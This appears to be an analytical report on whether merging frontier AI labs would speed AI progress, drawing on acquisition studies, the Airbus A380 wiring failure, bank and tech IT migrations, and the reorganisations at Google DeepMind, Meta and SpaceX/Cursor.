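Penn State Smeal's summary recommends against switching from autonomy to integration during the most exploratory phase of development. In AI, that phase comes between model generations, before researchers settle the design of the next model. This is also when engineers can most safely change training stacks. A merged lab could separate the two changes by reorganising its research groups once a large run had started and its design was fixed, then switching stacks after the run ended.

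### Acquisitions by technology companies

Patents are an even rougher measure in software. Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025), in *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, studied more than 1,000 start-up purchases by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Only 24% of Google's targets and 17% of Facebook's had any patents, compared with 70% of Qualcomm's, so a study based on patents would miss most of the start-ups that Google and Facebook bought.

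Where the targets did have patents, the buyer and other companies cited those patents more after the deal than they cited comparable ones. The increase was smaller when the buyer kept more of the target's staff. Ederer and colleagues suggest that departing employees spread the ideas elsewhere. More citations may therefore mean that know-how is leaking to competitors, which would be a serious problem for a secret government project.

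The paper's figures for the share of acquired employees who had left after three years range from about half to more than 60%. Matched employees of the buyers left less than half as often. The paper does not measure how much the remaining staff produced.

Patenting in the start-ups' technical fields had usually been rising before the purchase. It rose faster afterwards in fields where many more acquisitions followed. In fields where no more followed, it fell relative to fields that had no acquisitions at all. Buyers presumably return to the fields that look most promising, so this doesn't show that repeated acquisitions stimulate research. Ederer and colleagues excluded large deals for companies with extensive patent portfolios, which would have been closer to a merger of labs.

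Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of mergers between AI labs. There have been too few such mergers to study statistically, and patents would capture little of the labs' work, since a lab may keep a better training method secret or publish it without applying for a patent. Patent counts can also change because of legal policy. A merged lab could file more patents because it had more patent lawyers, or fewer because it had become more secretive, even if its research output had moved in the opposite direction.

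### Adjusting the estimates for frontier labs

A merger of frontier labs would differ from the deals in these studies in several ways, and the differences push in opposite directions.

| Difference | Effect on the expected loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The labs do very similar work | Smaller | Each side can judge and use the other's research, though it has less to learn |
| The labs are close in size | Larger | The merger disrupts most of the staff, instead of a small group of newcomers |
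| A government orders the merger | Larger | Companies choose partners they expect to fit, while an order could join labs that would never have agreed |
| The project is meant to gain speed | Smaller | Its managers have no reason to cut research to save money |
| The labs pool their chips | Smaller | Researchers can run more or larger experiments, if their software works on the extra chips |
| Patents record AI research badly | Unknown | The count may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to research |

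Nobody can add these effects up, but it is possible to work out how large a slowdown would matter. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic merged without any interruption and had 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Suppose also, as in the earlier illustration, that better algorithms would have tripled the value of OpenAI's compute every year, and that the merger permanently slowed this progress by a fraction x. The merged lab's algorithms would fall behind by a factor of 3ˣ each year, which would cancel the gain from the extra compute after

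ln 2.6 / (x × ln 3) years

This would take nearly seven years with the 13% fall in patents that Verginer and colleagues found, about three years with their 30% fall in citation-weighted patents, and about 17 months with Seru's 60% fall. The calculation treats patents as a better measure of algorithmic progress than they are. It also leaves out any benefit from having more researchers work on the same problem.

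A loss of the size seen in biotechnology would therefore not ruin a merger meant to gain speed over the next two years. An initial stoppage could do more damage, but it would be hard to detect in these studies, which mostly count patents by year. A company that stopped all research for seven months and then recovered completely would lose 12% of its output over five years, nearly as much as a company that worked 13% more slowly throughout.

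## Case reports of the A380 and other system integrations

Individual cases can show interruptions that do not appear in yearly patent counts. The best documented case is the Airbus A380, a double-decker airliner. Its deliveries slipped by about two years, largely because wiring designed in Germany did not fit when workers in France joined the fuselage. Most of the evidence comes from speeches, a parliamentary hearing and press reports from 2006 and 2007, when the people involved had reasons to blame one another. Such reports can show in detail how an integration went wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often integrations go wrong.

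### How the wires came up short

Airbus began in 1970 as a consortium. *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution* (Le Grand and Ries, 2007), a French Senate report, describes how each national company built its part of an aircraft in its own factories and billed the consortium for it. Airbus became a single company only in 2000, when its parent, EADS, was created. The A380 was the new group's first big project. The Hamburg plant built much of the fuselage, and the Toulouse plant did the final assembly.

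Noël Forgeard, then Airbus's chief executive, asked engineers in every country to use version 5 of Catia, a program for designing parts in 3D. The German engineers kept using version 4, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires*. Everyone's work was supposed to end up in a digital mock-up, a 3D model of the whole aircraft that showed where each part would go.

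The Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* reports that the older software displayed the A380's wiring in two dimensions and the newer software in three, so some changes that came out of flight tests did not carry over. A two-dimensional diagram shows which connectors a wire joins, but an engineer also needs the wire's path around brackets, ducts and walls to find its length. If a wire runs 4 metres along a floor and then 1.5 metres up a wall, a plan seen from above shows only the 4 metres. According to Tom Williams, the Airbus executive who took over production, the Germans also entered their work into the mock-up in ways that distorted it. The mock-up could therefore show a harness, or bundle of wires, fitting where it did not.

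Some errors came from the model itself rather than from moving files between programs. Williams explained in AINonline's *Airbus gets to grips with wire woes* (2006) that bends shorten aluminium wires more than copper ones, and that the model did not allow for this properly. A cable that ran the length of the aircraft might end half a metre short.

Airbus first noticed the bottlenecks in spring 2005, but it shipped unfinished sections to Toulouse to avoid slowing the production line. Andreas Fehring, who managed the A380 programme there, described the consequences to Kingsley-Jones of Flight International. Each new connection in a wire adds electrical resistance, so workers often had to replace a whole harness rather than lengthen a short wire. They also had to repeat every fix on each aircraft already built, so a change that took 100 hours per aircraft took 1,300 hours across three test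 aircraft and ten others.

Installing the wiring should have taken two months per aircraft but took nearly six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*. At the planned rate of four aircraft a month, a two-month job needs room for eight aircraft at a time. If the job takes six months, the same eight places produce only about 1.3 aircraft a month.

### Three delays and 25 aircraft wired by hand

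Airbus announced six-month delays to the A380 in June 2005 and June 2006, and a further delay averaging one year in October 2006. The number of aircraft it planned to deliver by the end of 2009 fell from 107 to 80 and then to 39, according to FlightGlobal's *Full A380 production will not be achieved until 2010*.

The estimated cost rose as quickly. In June 2006, EADS warned that the delays would reduce its profits by €2 billion, and by October the figure was €4.8 billion (European Sources Online, *Superjet crisis to cost EADS over £3bn*, 2006). Louis Gallois, who took over Airbus that month, told French deputies that the delays would also drain €6.3 billion in cash between 2006 and 2010 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 12*, 2006).

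Christian Streiff, Airbus's chief executive from July to October 2006, seriously considered stopping the A380 production line. His sales chief objected that restarting it might take two years, by which time many of the 166 orders would be gone. Streiff instead decided to finish the first aircraft with the existing tools while other engineers installed common tools and redid the wiring design. He announced this plan in a speech that FlightGlobal (2006) published in full. He also put one manager in charge of all A380 work in Hamburg, with a team that worked in one place and reviewed progress twice a day.

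Airbus had to build the first 25 aircraft at a very high extra cost. Its staff called this "haute couture" production, according to Schwartz's *Big plane, big problems* in Fortune. Airbus flew assembled planes from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers tore out the wiring that did not fit and replaced it by hand. At one point nearly 3,000 visiting workers were in Toulouse, including more than 1,000 engineers from Hamburg. The common design platform would be ready for the 26th aircraft, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet* (2007). Airbus expected to reach that point by the end of 2008, about eight years after EADS was created.

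The emergency work may have had a lasting benefit. *Learning from a Drastic Failure* (Dörfler and Baumann, 2014) found that even imperfect improvised fixes can prepare an organisation for more systematic change. For its next airliner, the A350, Airbus gave up to 4,000 people a day access to one shared mock-up. Updates reached every site in a few minutes instead of several days, according to Dassault Systèmes' *Airbus*. Dassault sells the software, so it naturally presents the project as a success.

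### Whether the software was to blame

Streiff's speech does not fit well with the many retellings that reduce the A380's problems to Catia 4 against Catia 5. He said that tools at different sites had been incompatible, yet the proven tools he wanted everyone to use included Catia 4. The version Hamburg used probably mattered less than whether the sites' tools worked together and people knew how to use them. In its own announcement, reproduced in domain-b's *Airbus confirms further A380 delay and launches company restructuring plan* (2006), Airbus blamed the late introduction of the mock-up and staff who were still learning to use it.

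Another EADS company, the helicopter maker Eurocopter, used both versions of Catia at sites in France and Germany without serious trouble. Shelley credits a program that let staff view files from either version (*What can go wrong when you give IT the large*). This was an easier test than the A380, because most of Eurocopter's designers were still on version 4 and a helicopter has far less wiring. Still, the case shows that a company can sometimes work with incompatible tools if it carefully manages the files exchanged between them.

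Fehring put more weight on the number of design changes. Bench tests, flight tests and airlines' requests had produced many more than Airbus expected. Airbus had made the airlines finalise their cabin designs so early that some had not thought their choices through, and it was trying to customise aircraft while increasing production. These decisions would have caused rework with any software, but the software problems and the number of changes multiplied each other's effects. If there are twice as many changes as planned and each takes three times as long, engineers have six times as much work.

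Streiff and Gallois both thought the underlying problem was that Airbus had never finished merging. Gallois told the deputies that the four companies had merged in law but not in their industrial processes, and that each country had kept its own parallel hierarchy. Streiff added that managers had not disclosed bad news. A French union leader accused the Germans of hiding the problem to protect their jobs.

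Both executives were new and wanted support for a restructuring plan, which gave them a reason to blame the organisation they had inherited. AP's *Probe blames management errors for EADS problems* reports that the French Senate's inquiry also blamed a power struggle at the top of EADS. But incomplete integration explains why incompatible tools lasted for six years after the merger, which the other accounts do not. An earlier Manufacturing Management article, *Right first time for the Airbus A380*, had presented the digital mock-up as Airbus's answer to its divided sites and systems. Airbus had a suitable plan but lacked a manager who could make every site follow it. The incompatible software that helped cause the delay was therefore itself a result of the unfinished merger.

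### Four companies that tried to join their systems

Sprint and Nextel, two American mobile phone companies, merged in August 2005. Sprint's network used a radio technology called CDMA, while Nextel's used iDEN, which let customers talk to a group at the push of a button. A phone made for one network could not use the other. The merged company wanted everyone on one network but kept iDEN running for nearly eight years, until June 2013. In early 2008 it wrote down the value of its past acquisitions, mainly Nextel, by nearly $30 billion. The incompatible networks were only part of the reason, because customers were also leaving over other problems, such as poor service.

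The British bank TSB tried to replace everything much faster. Its accounts were on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move them to a version of Sabadell's own banking platform. *TSB Bank plc* (2022), a notice from the regulator, describes how Sabadell's technology subsidiary, Sabis, designed and tested this version between 2015 and 2018. It was based largely on a platform that worked in Spain, but needed so much adaptation for Britain that it was unproven there. More than 70 suppliers and 1,400 people took part, according to ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration*.

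When TSB moved its customers in April 2018, up to 1.9 million of them could not bank online, some for several weeks (BBC, *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). Computer Weekly reported that others could see strangers' accounts. The failure cost £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*).

TSB commissioned the law firm Slaughter and May to find out why its IT migration had gone wrong. The firm concluded that neither the platform nor Sabis had been ready. Sabis had recommended testing only one of the two new data centres, to avoid interrupting cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. According to Tech Monitor, TSB's chairman said the review did not give the full picture, and the lawyers complained of obstacles to analysing the defects.

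As a precaution, the bank had moved cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app in earlier stages, IT Europa reports. But the final step moved far more customer records at once than the bank had tested.

Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 and announced in 2019 that LinkedIn would make a similar move, from its own data centres to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In June 2022 LinkedIn's chief technology officer told staff that the project was on hold. According to his memo, quoted in DCD's *LinkedIn pauses plans to close data centers and move to Microsoft Azure*, demand for Azure was so high that the companies preferred to give the capacity to outside customers.

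The memo's explanation is plausible, but it is also the most flattering one for a company that sells cloud services. The title of Techzine's *LinkedIn snubs Azure migration, wants to hang on to its own tools* suggests that LinkedIn preferred its own software. LinkedIn still uses Azure for tasks such as translation and video, and invested in another data centre of its own. Neither company has published the cost of the abandoned work. Users noticed nothing, so at worst the change of plan was expensive.

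Unlike LinkedIn, Instagram moved to its new owner's data centres. It ran on rented Amazon servers when Facebook bought it in 2012. Its engineers wanted to move one service at a time, but the two companies' internal network addresses overlapped, so their servers could not communicate directly. The engineers first moved Instagram to a private network within Amazon, where they could choose new addresses, and then to Facebook's data centres over a direct link. They finished by mid-2014 and reported no interruption for users.

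### What the successful move had in its favour

Instagram differed from the other cases in several ways that are relevant to a merged lab.

| Case | Old system during the change | Authority over both sides | Tests of the joined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A380 | Still in use for the first 25 aircraft | Weak until 2006 | Too late; workers found the mismatch while building aircraft |
| Sprint–Nextel | In use for nearly eight years | One company, at first with two headquarters | Of little help, since the radio systems could not be joined |
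| TSB | No easy way back after the last step | Sabadell's own subsidiary led the work | Only one of two data centres |
| LinkedIn | Still in use | Microsoft, though LinkedIn kept its own engineers | The companies stopped first |
| Instagram | In use until each part had moved | Facebook | In live use, as the parts moved |

Running the old and new systems side by side lets engineers switch back if something breaks. It also requires spare capacity, which is why a shortage of Azure servers could stop LinkedIn's move. A merged lab would have the same problem with chips, but it could move in steps. If it served customers with 800,000 accelerators and moved a tenth of the traffic at a time, it would need about 80,000 spare accelerators. Once the first tenth was running properly on the new system, the chips it had used before would be free for the next. This works only if the new stack runs on those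 chips, or if the lab has enough of the chips it does run on.

Sprint's experience shows that a parallel run also needs an end date. Sprint ran two networks for years, each with its own towers, engineers and phones. The old system should stay until the new one has passed its tests, and somebody must then have the power to switch it off.

Forgeard could ask Hamburg to change its software, but evidently could not require it. Hans Weber, an aviation consultant, told the Los Angeles Times that Airbus "never really forced people" to give up their old methods. A merged lab would need a technical head who could decide, for example, which framework every team must use for the next model.

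Whoever has authority over an integration also needs someone to check their work. Because Sabis belonged to the same group, TSB did not assess it as it would have an outside supplier, according to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*. The platform had more than 2,000 defects when it went live, but the board knew of only about 800, according to a BBC report reproduced by Eloti Designs. If a merged lab adopted OpenAI's stack, OpenAI's engineers would be poor judges of whether it was ready for everyone else. DeepMind's and Anthropic's engineers would have more reason to look for faults, and they should be able to report them directly to the person who decides when to switch.

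Tests matter most where the two sides meet. If two training stacks each have 20 components that might have to work together, there are 400 untried cross-company pairs, and testing each stack separately would cover none of them. TSB's tests were also too small to reveal the problems that arose with the whole customer base, according to Computer Weekly. Having learned from the A380, Airbus later tested a replica of the A350's cabin that was as close to the real one as possible, according to AirInsight. Before committing to a run of several months, a merged lab could rehearse by training for a few days on the full cluster and forcing some machines to fail.

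Five cases are far too few to prove any of this, and journalists did not choose them at random. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 system migrations succeed, and the press covers every failure but only one in 20 successes. A reader would find reports of 100 failures and 45 successes, and might conclude that 69% of migrations fail when the true figure is 10%. These cases are more useful for learning what to test than for estimating how often integrations fail.

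### Where AI labs differ from aircraft

Merged labs could easily repeat Airbus's mistake of sharing a model that each site reads differently. A researcher at one lab might improve a data filter or an attention kernel, and an engineer at another might introduce a small error when porting it to their own framework. Both teams would then believe they were using the same component. Managers facing a deadline might also pass unfinished work to the next team and hope to repair it later, as happened at Airbus.

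But an A380 is useless until its nose, fuselage and wings fit together, while labs can keep separate models and products for as long as they like. Software is also easier to correct. Airbus had to repeat a 100-hour fix on 13 aircraft, whereas a lab can correct a kernel once and copy the new version to every cluster.

A faulty training run is like a badly wired aircraft. If an error has distorted the weights for six weeks, correcting the code does not repair them, and the lab may have to return to a checkpoint from before the error and train again. The labs should therefore be much more cautious about joining their systems for a large run than for serving customers or generating data.

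These companies' timelines look discouraging at first because all are far longer than the seven-month break-even delay for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Streiff ordered common tools in July 2006, and Airbus expected them to be ready nearly two and a half years later. TSB spent about three years on its new platform, and Instagram needed up to two years after its purchase.

But the break-even delay measures lost progress, not the length of the project. Instagram kept running and gaining users while its engineers moved it, and Airbus delivered a record number of its other aircraft in 2006. If the merged labs kept training and releasing models on their old stacks, they could spend two years building a common one and lose only the work of the engineers and chips they assigned to it. If they stopped all large training runs until the new stack was ready, they would lose the full two years.

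## Case reports of AI labs that were merged or rebuilt

Three companies have reorganised large AI labs in recent years. Google merged two research groups it already owned. Meta hired people from its rivals and rebuilt its lab. SpaceX took over xAI and then Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Nobody has merged two frontier labs with different owners, so these are the nearest cases. The evidence is mostly executives' memos and interviews, company announcements and press reports. These sources are reliable enough for dates and stated intentions, but the companies have published almost nothing that shows how much the reorganisations themselves achieved.

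### One owner, two labs

Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in 2011, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, according to Fortune (2024). On Latent Space's podcast *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean recalled writing in a one-page memo that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain and other parts of Google Research had separate projects on language models and on models that handle images as well as text, and DeepMind had its own, Chinchilla and Flamingo. These projects split Google's best people and chips between them. Dean proposed a single model that could handle every medium from the start. It became Gemini, a name he chose partly because the two organisations were like twins coming together.

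Google had also given researchers quotas of compute. One of the podcast's hosts said that a manager who had worked at both Google and OpenAI thought OpenAI would bet everything on one project, while everyone at Google had a quota. Dean said he "would somewhat agree".

Google announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became head of the new Google DeepMind, while Dean gave up managing large teams to become Google's chief scientist (Alba and Love (2023), *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Gizmodo reported that Hassabis promised the merged group more computing infrastructure in a letter to staff. He later said that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg (2026), *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). If each group had controlled half of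 the chips, pooling them would have doubled the compute available to a single project, which is equivalent to about five months of growth in compute.

The first Gemini models came out on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the merger, and the largest followed in February 2024. In May 2023, Google released another language model, PaLM 2, and said that Gemini was already in training. The two groups had probably begun their joint work before the merger was official, so it may have taken longer than seven and a half months.

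Google also avoided most of the obstacles described in earlier sections. Brain and DeepMind already had the same owner, so they had no leases to renegotiate and no rival shareholders to satisfy. Both trained their models on TPUs in Google's data centres, and both used the JAX framework, Brain for its language model PaLM and DeepMind for Chinchilla. OpenAI and DeepMind would start with none of this in common. They might still match Google's time if AI agents did much of the porting, but Google's merger isn't evidence that they could.

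Even with these advantages, Google was still consolidating a year later. In April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining teams building models in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind. The move would put the most compute-intensive work in one place and give product teams a single point of contact for models. Google had also unified its machine-learning infrastructure teams over the previous year, and Pichai said this allowed "smarter compute allocation". He credited the 2023 merger with speeding up Gemini but gave no figures.

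### Two research cultures

People comparing the old groups often describe Brain as a place where researchers chose their own projects and DeepMind as one where leaders set the direction. The evidence about Brain is good. Google promised on its page about the team that members would set their own research agenda and publish regularly at academic conferences. A researcher Google had laid off wrote in *Why did Google Brain exist?* that this "freewheeling, bottom-up" culture had arguably produced Brain's breakthroughs.

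The description of DeepMind has less support. DeepMind was famous for large projects with a fixed goal, such as beating the best human Go players or predicting the shapes of proteins, which fits the idea of direction from the top. But Alba and Love report that people inside Google saw it as working on ideas that might have no direct use in products. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), a personal blog post, describes DeepMind as academic and deliberate, and Brain as faster and more interested in products. That is hard to reconcile with the former Brain researcher's account, which deserves more weight because it is first-hand, while the blog doesn't name its sources.

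In April 2026, Demis Hassabis described the merger as combining Brain's compute with DeepMind's research culture and returning to the habits of a start-up, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, so he would naturally see it that way, but former Brain researchers might not agree that compute was their main contribution.

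The biggest change for researchers was probably in who decided which experiments to run. A researcher with a compute quota can test an odd idea without persuading anyone that it is worthwhile, but with a single model like Gemini, someone has to choose between the large experiments. According to the blog post, managers began to judge projects partly by their relevance to Gemini and Google's products. Sifted also reported uncertainty about what the merger meant for people whose research was further from commercial use.

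Publication also slowed. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The merger may not have caused this, since OpenAI had also become more secretive without a merger.

Credit is also harder to assign on a project of this size. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, and several of them became well known for it. The 2023 technical report on Gemini is credited to the "Gemini Team" and lists hundreds of contributors by role. A researcher who improved one part of Gemini may struggle to prove it to a future employer, and could reasonably prefer a smaller lab.

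Under Pichai's 2024 plan, Google Research kept basic work on algorithms, computing systems and applied science outside the merged lab. The merger statistics suggest a similar compromise for exploratory groups.

### Departures and a comeback

Google DeepMind's two best-known leaders both gave up their jobs on 5 August 2026, three years after the merger. Hassabis handed the daily running of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior engineer.

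Google presented this as good news, but the lab was having a bad year. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis wanted time to work on the future of AGI and that Google would invest in Dean's company. A spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*). Pichai had said in May that Google's next major model would arrive in June, but the expected model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out. Poor morale contributed to the delay, according to reporting cited by Mills (2026) in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Several leading researchers had already left for competitors.

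The harshest criticism came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) blamed poor compute allocation and a slow, bureaucratic culture. They estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs Google would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 were going directly to Anthropic, in addition to those that Google Cloud rents out. In their view, Google Cloud had won a long fight with Gemini for chips. They also noted that Kavukcuoglu was the only Gemini co-lead still at Google.

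Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has said that selling compute to a competitor is a natural part of being a "platform company". Kan and colleagues estimated Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and expected Google's outside sales of AI compute and TPUs to approach $200 billion by the end of 2027.

If this account of the chips is right, the 2023 merger stopped Brain and DeepMind from competing with each other for compute, but the combined lab still faced a larger competition with Google's customers. A merged frontier lab could face the same problem if its owner also sold compute. Kan and colleagues think Meta and SpaceX have handled this better by renting out spare capacity on terms that let them take it back.

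In SemiAnalysis, Kan and colleagues gave Google a "zero" chance of having the best model again. This forecast turned out much worse than their diagnosis. On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which at first only a small group of security specialists could use. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. Mills reports that, by Google's own account, it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests. She also cites a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model disappointing. Google called that report inaccurate.

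*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes a stronger version released four weeks later. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that it scored 59 on the latest index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. That put it first, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although Claude was still better at programming.

Much of this work must have been done under the leaders whom the critics blamed, so the new management can't take all the credit. Hassabis had already praised Gemini 4's progress in his August note, and Carbon appeared only 12 weeks after he stepped back.

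### Meta starts again

Meta reorganised its research after the failure of Llama 4, which it released in April 2025. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival labs, reportedly with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

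Meta's hiring is a useful case because the recruits brought their experience without their old employers' code, data or chips. Meta already had plenty of chips. If a lab lacked only know-how, hiring would be a cheaper way to get it than a merger, even at the prices Meta paid.

Meta released Muse Spark, the unit's first model, on 8 April 2026, ten months after Wang's appointment. Wang said Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI stack from scratch, with "new infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines", according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). Meta had delayed the model after it fell short of rivals in internal tests.

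Meta's nine months is the best public figure for how long a rich and determined company needs to build a new training stack. That is longer than the seven-month break-even delay for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, even though Meta did not have to satisfy several formerly independent labs. Meta also went a full year between releasing Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Google avoided such a gap by releasing PaLM 2 while it worked on Gemini.

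Meta claims it can now match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If better algorithms tripled the value of compute every year, as in the earlier illustration, a tenfold gain would take about two years, but Meta says it took one. Part of the gain probably came from catching up, because Maverick was a poor model for its time and rivals may already have had some of the same improvements.

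Outsiders cannot check the figure because the model's size, architecture, training data and methods are undisclosed, according to *Life After Llama*. Accounts also differ on what the claim covers. *Life After Llama* describes it as compute for training, while The Next Web links the saving to a technique that teaches the model to reason in fewer tokens. Meta also has a poor record on reporting its own results, since it used special versions of Llama 4 to raise the published scores and later admitted it.

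Muse Spark's results at launch were respectable but uneven. It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index with 52 points, behind two models with 57 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 53. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 42.5, while the best models from Google and OpenAI scored about 76. It led on a difficult medical test, for which Meta had prepared data with more than 1,000 physicians. In July an updated version was still behind the leaders on at least one coding leaderboard, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026).

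Meta's *Muse Wonder* (12 October 2026) introduced two larger models as the next step on the company's "scaling ladder", in which Meta uses each model to test the methods for a bigger one. The stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, came second on the Artificial Analysis index with 56 points (Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*).

Later that month Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, and the ranking changed.

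| Model | Score in mid-October | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |

Muse Wonder Full went from three points ahead of Astra to seven points behind it because the tests were different. A few points on one index are therefore a poor basis for judging Meta's reorganisation or Google's.

The rebuild also caused friction. Weiss reports that employees found it jarring as Wang and Zuckerberg replaced the old organisation. In March 2026 Meta created another AI engineering unit, outside Wang's control, to supply data for its models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was protecting himself in case Wang failed. Meta moved engineers into applied AI work to help collect data, and some of them found the work mind-numbing. Engineers whose stack is dropped in a merger might end up with similar work, and the best of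 them could easily find jobs elsewhere.

### xAI, SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, earlier in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). The legal merger mainly changed who paid for the chips. It posed few of the engineering problems that rival labs would face, because SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own and so no training stack to reconcile with xAI's.

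Cursor is a better test, since it had its own users, engineers and model-training programme. In April 2026, Cursor and SpaceX announced a partnership to train models. In June, days after going public, SpaceX signed a binding deal to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock (Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July, and the purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

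The companies released a joint model about three months after they became partners and a month before they had the same owner. That is much faster than Google or Meta, but Cursor could contribute to Grok, an existing family of models with its own stack and chips. Neither company has disclosed how much of Grok 4.5 came from Cursor.

Public information about what they share is patchy:

- Compute: Cursor (2026) expects access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", as it describes SpaceX's chips.
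- Teams: Cursor's staff will work on Grok and several products based on it while they continue to improve their own tools, according to Finance.ua's *SpaceX приобрела ИИ-стартап Cursor за $60 млрд*.
- Code: Neither company has said whether they now use one training codebase.

SpaceXAI had gone through job cuts and restructurings before the purchase of Cursor, and SpaceX was renting compute to Anthropic and Google. In August Musk told staff that the company "must succeed on the software front". SpaceX apparently had more chips than its own researchers could use well, so pooling more hardware would have helped little. Buying Cursor added skilled engineers and customers.

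Rival labs might benefit from a joint project on one model before merging. It would show them how well their engineers and software worked together, and they could end it without having to undo a merger.

### Merger, money or timing

These companies shared very different things, so the times in the table are not measurements of the same task.

| Case | Depth of integration | Shared hardware | Time to first joint model | Result |
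|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and DeepMind | From separate labs with one owner towards one team and stack | Both already used Google's TPUs | 7.5 months after the merger | Top model in late 2025, delays in 2026, top again in October 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | One team with a new stack, but no merger of companies | Meta's own fleet | 10 months after Wang's appointment | Fourth at launch; second, then further behind on a new index |
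| xAI and SpaceX | One owner | No second frontier lab's chips to add | Not applicable | Richer owner; later job cuts and restructurings |
| SpaceXAI and Cursor | Pooled compute and joint models; shared code undisclosed | Cursor gained access to SpaceX's GPUs | About 3 months after the partnership | Cheaper than competing models, according to the companies |

Judgments of Google depend heavily on when they were made. Kan and colleagues thought Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the world's best model in November 2025. By August 2026 they ranked Gemini eighth or ninth, and in October it ranked first on a major index. The two groups were merged throughout this period, so something other than the merger must explain most of the changes in Gemini's standing.

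Higher spending and ordinary growth in compute also make it hard to isolate the effect of merging. About 31 months passed between the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind and the release of Gemini 3. At fivefold growth a year, the compute for a frontier training run would have risen about 64-fold in that time, while pooling the compute of two equal groups could only have doubled it. Meta replaced its leaders, researchers and software at the same time, and planned to raise its capital spending from $72 billion in 2025 to between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026. Muse Spark might have been just as good if Meta had kept either its old software or its existing people.

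Companies also tend to reorganise when they are doing badly. Google merged its labs after ChatGPT overtook it, and Meta rebuilt its lab after Llama 4 failed. Some of the improvement afterwards would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad model is often followed by a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed near the frontier without a merger, so a merger isn't always necessary, but we can't infer from this rough comparison how Google would have done if Brain and DeepMind had stayed separate.

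Google could reduce the uncertainty with its own records. It presumably knows how many chip-hours Brain and DeepMind spent on the same experiments before April 2023, how long researchers waited for compute before and after the merger, and how many people left each group. Those figures would help other labs estimate the gains and losses from pooling, at least where the labs already share an owner and a type of chip.
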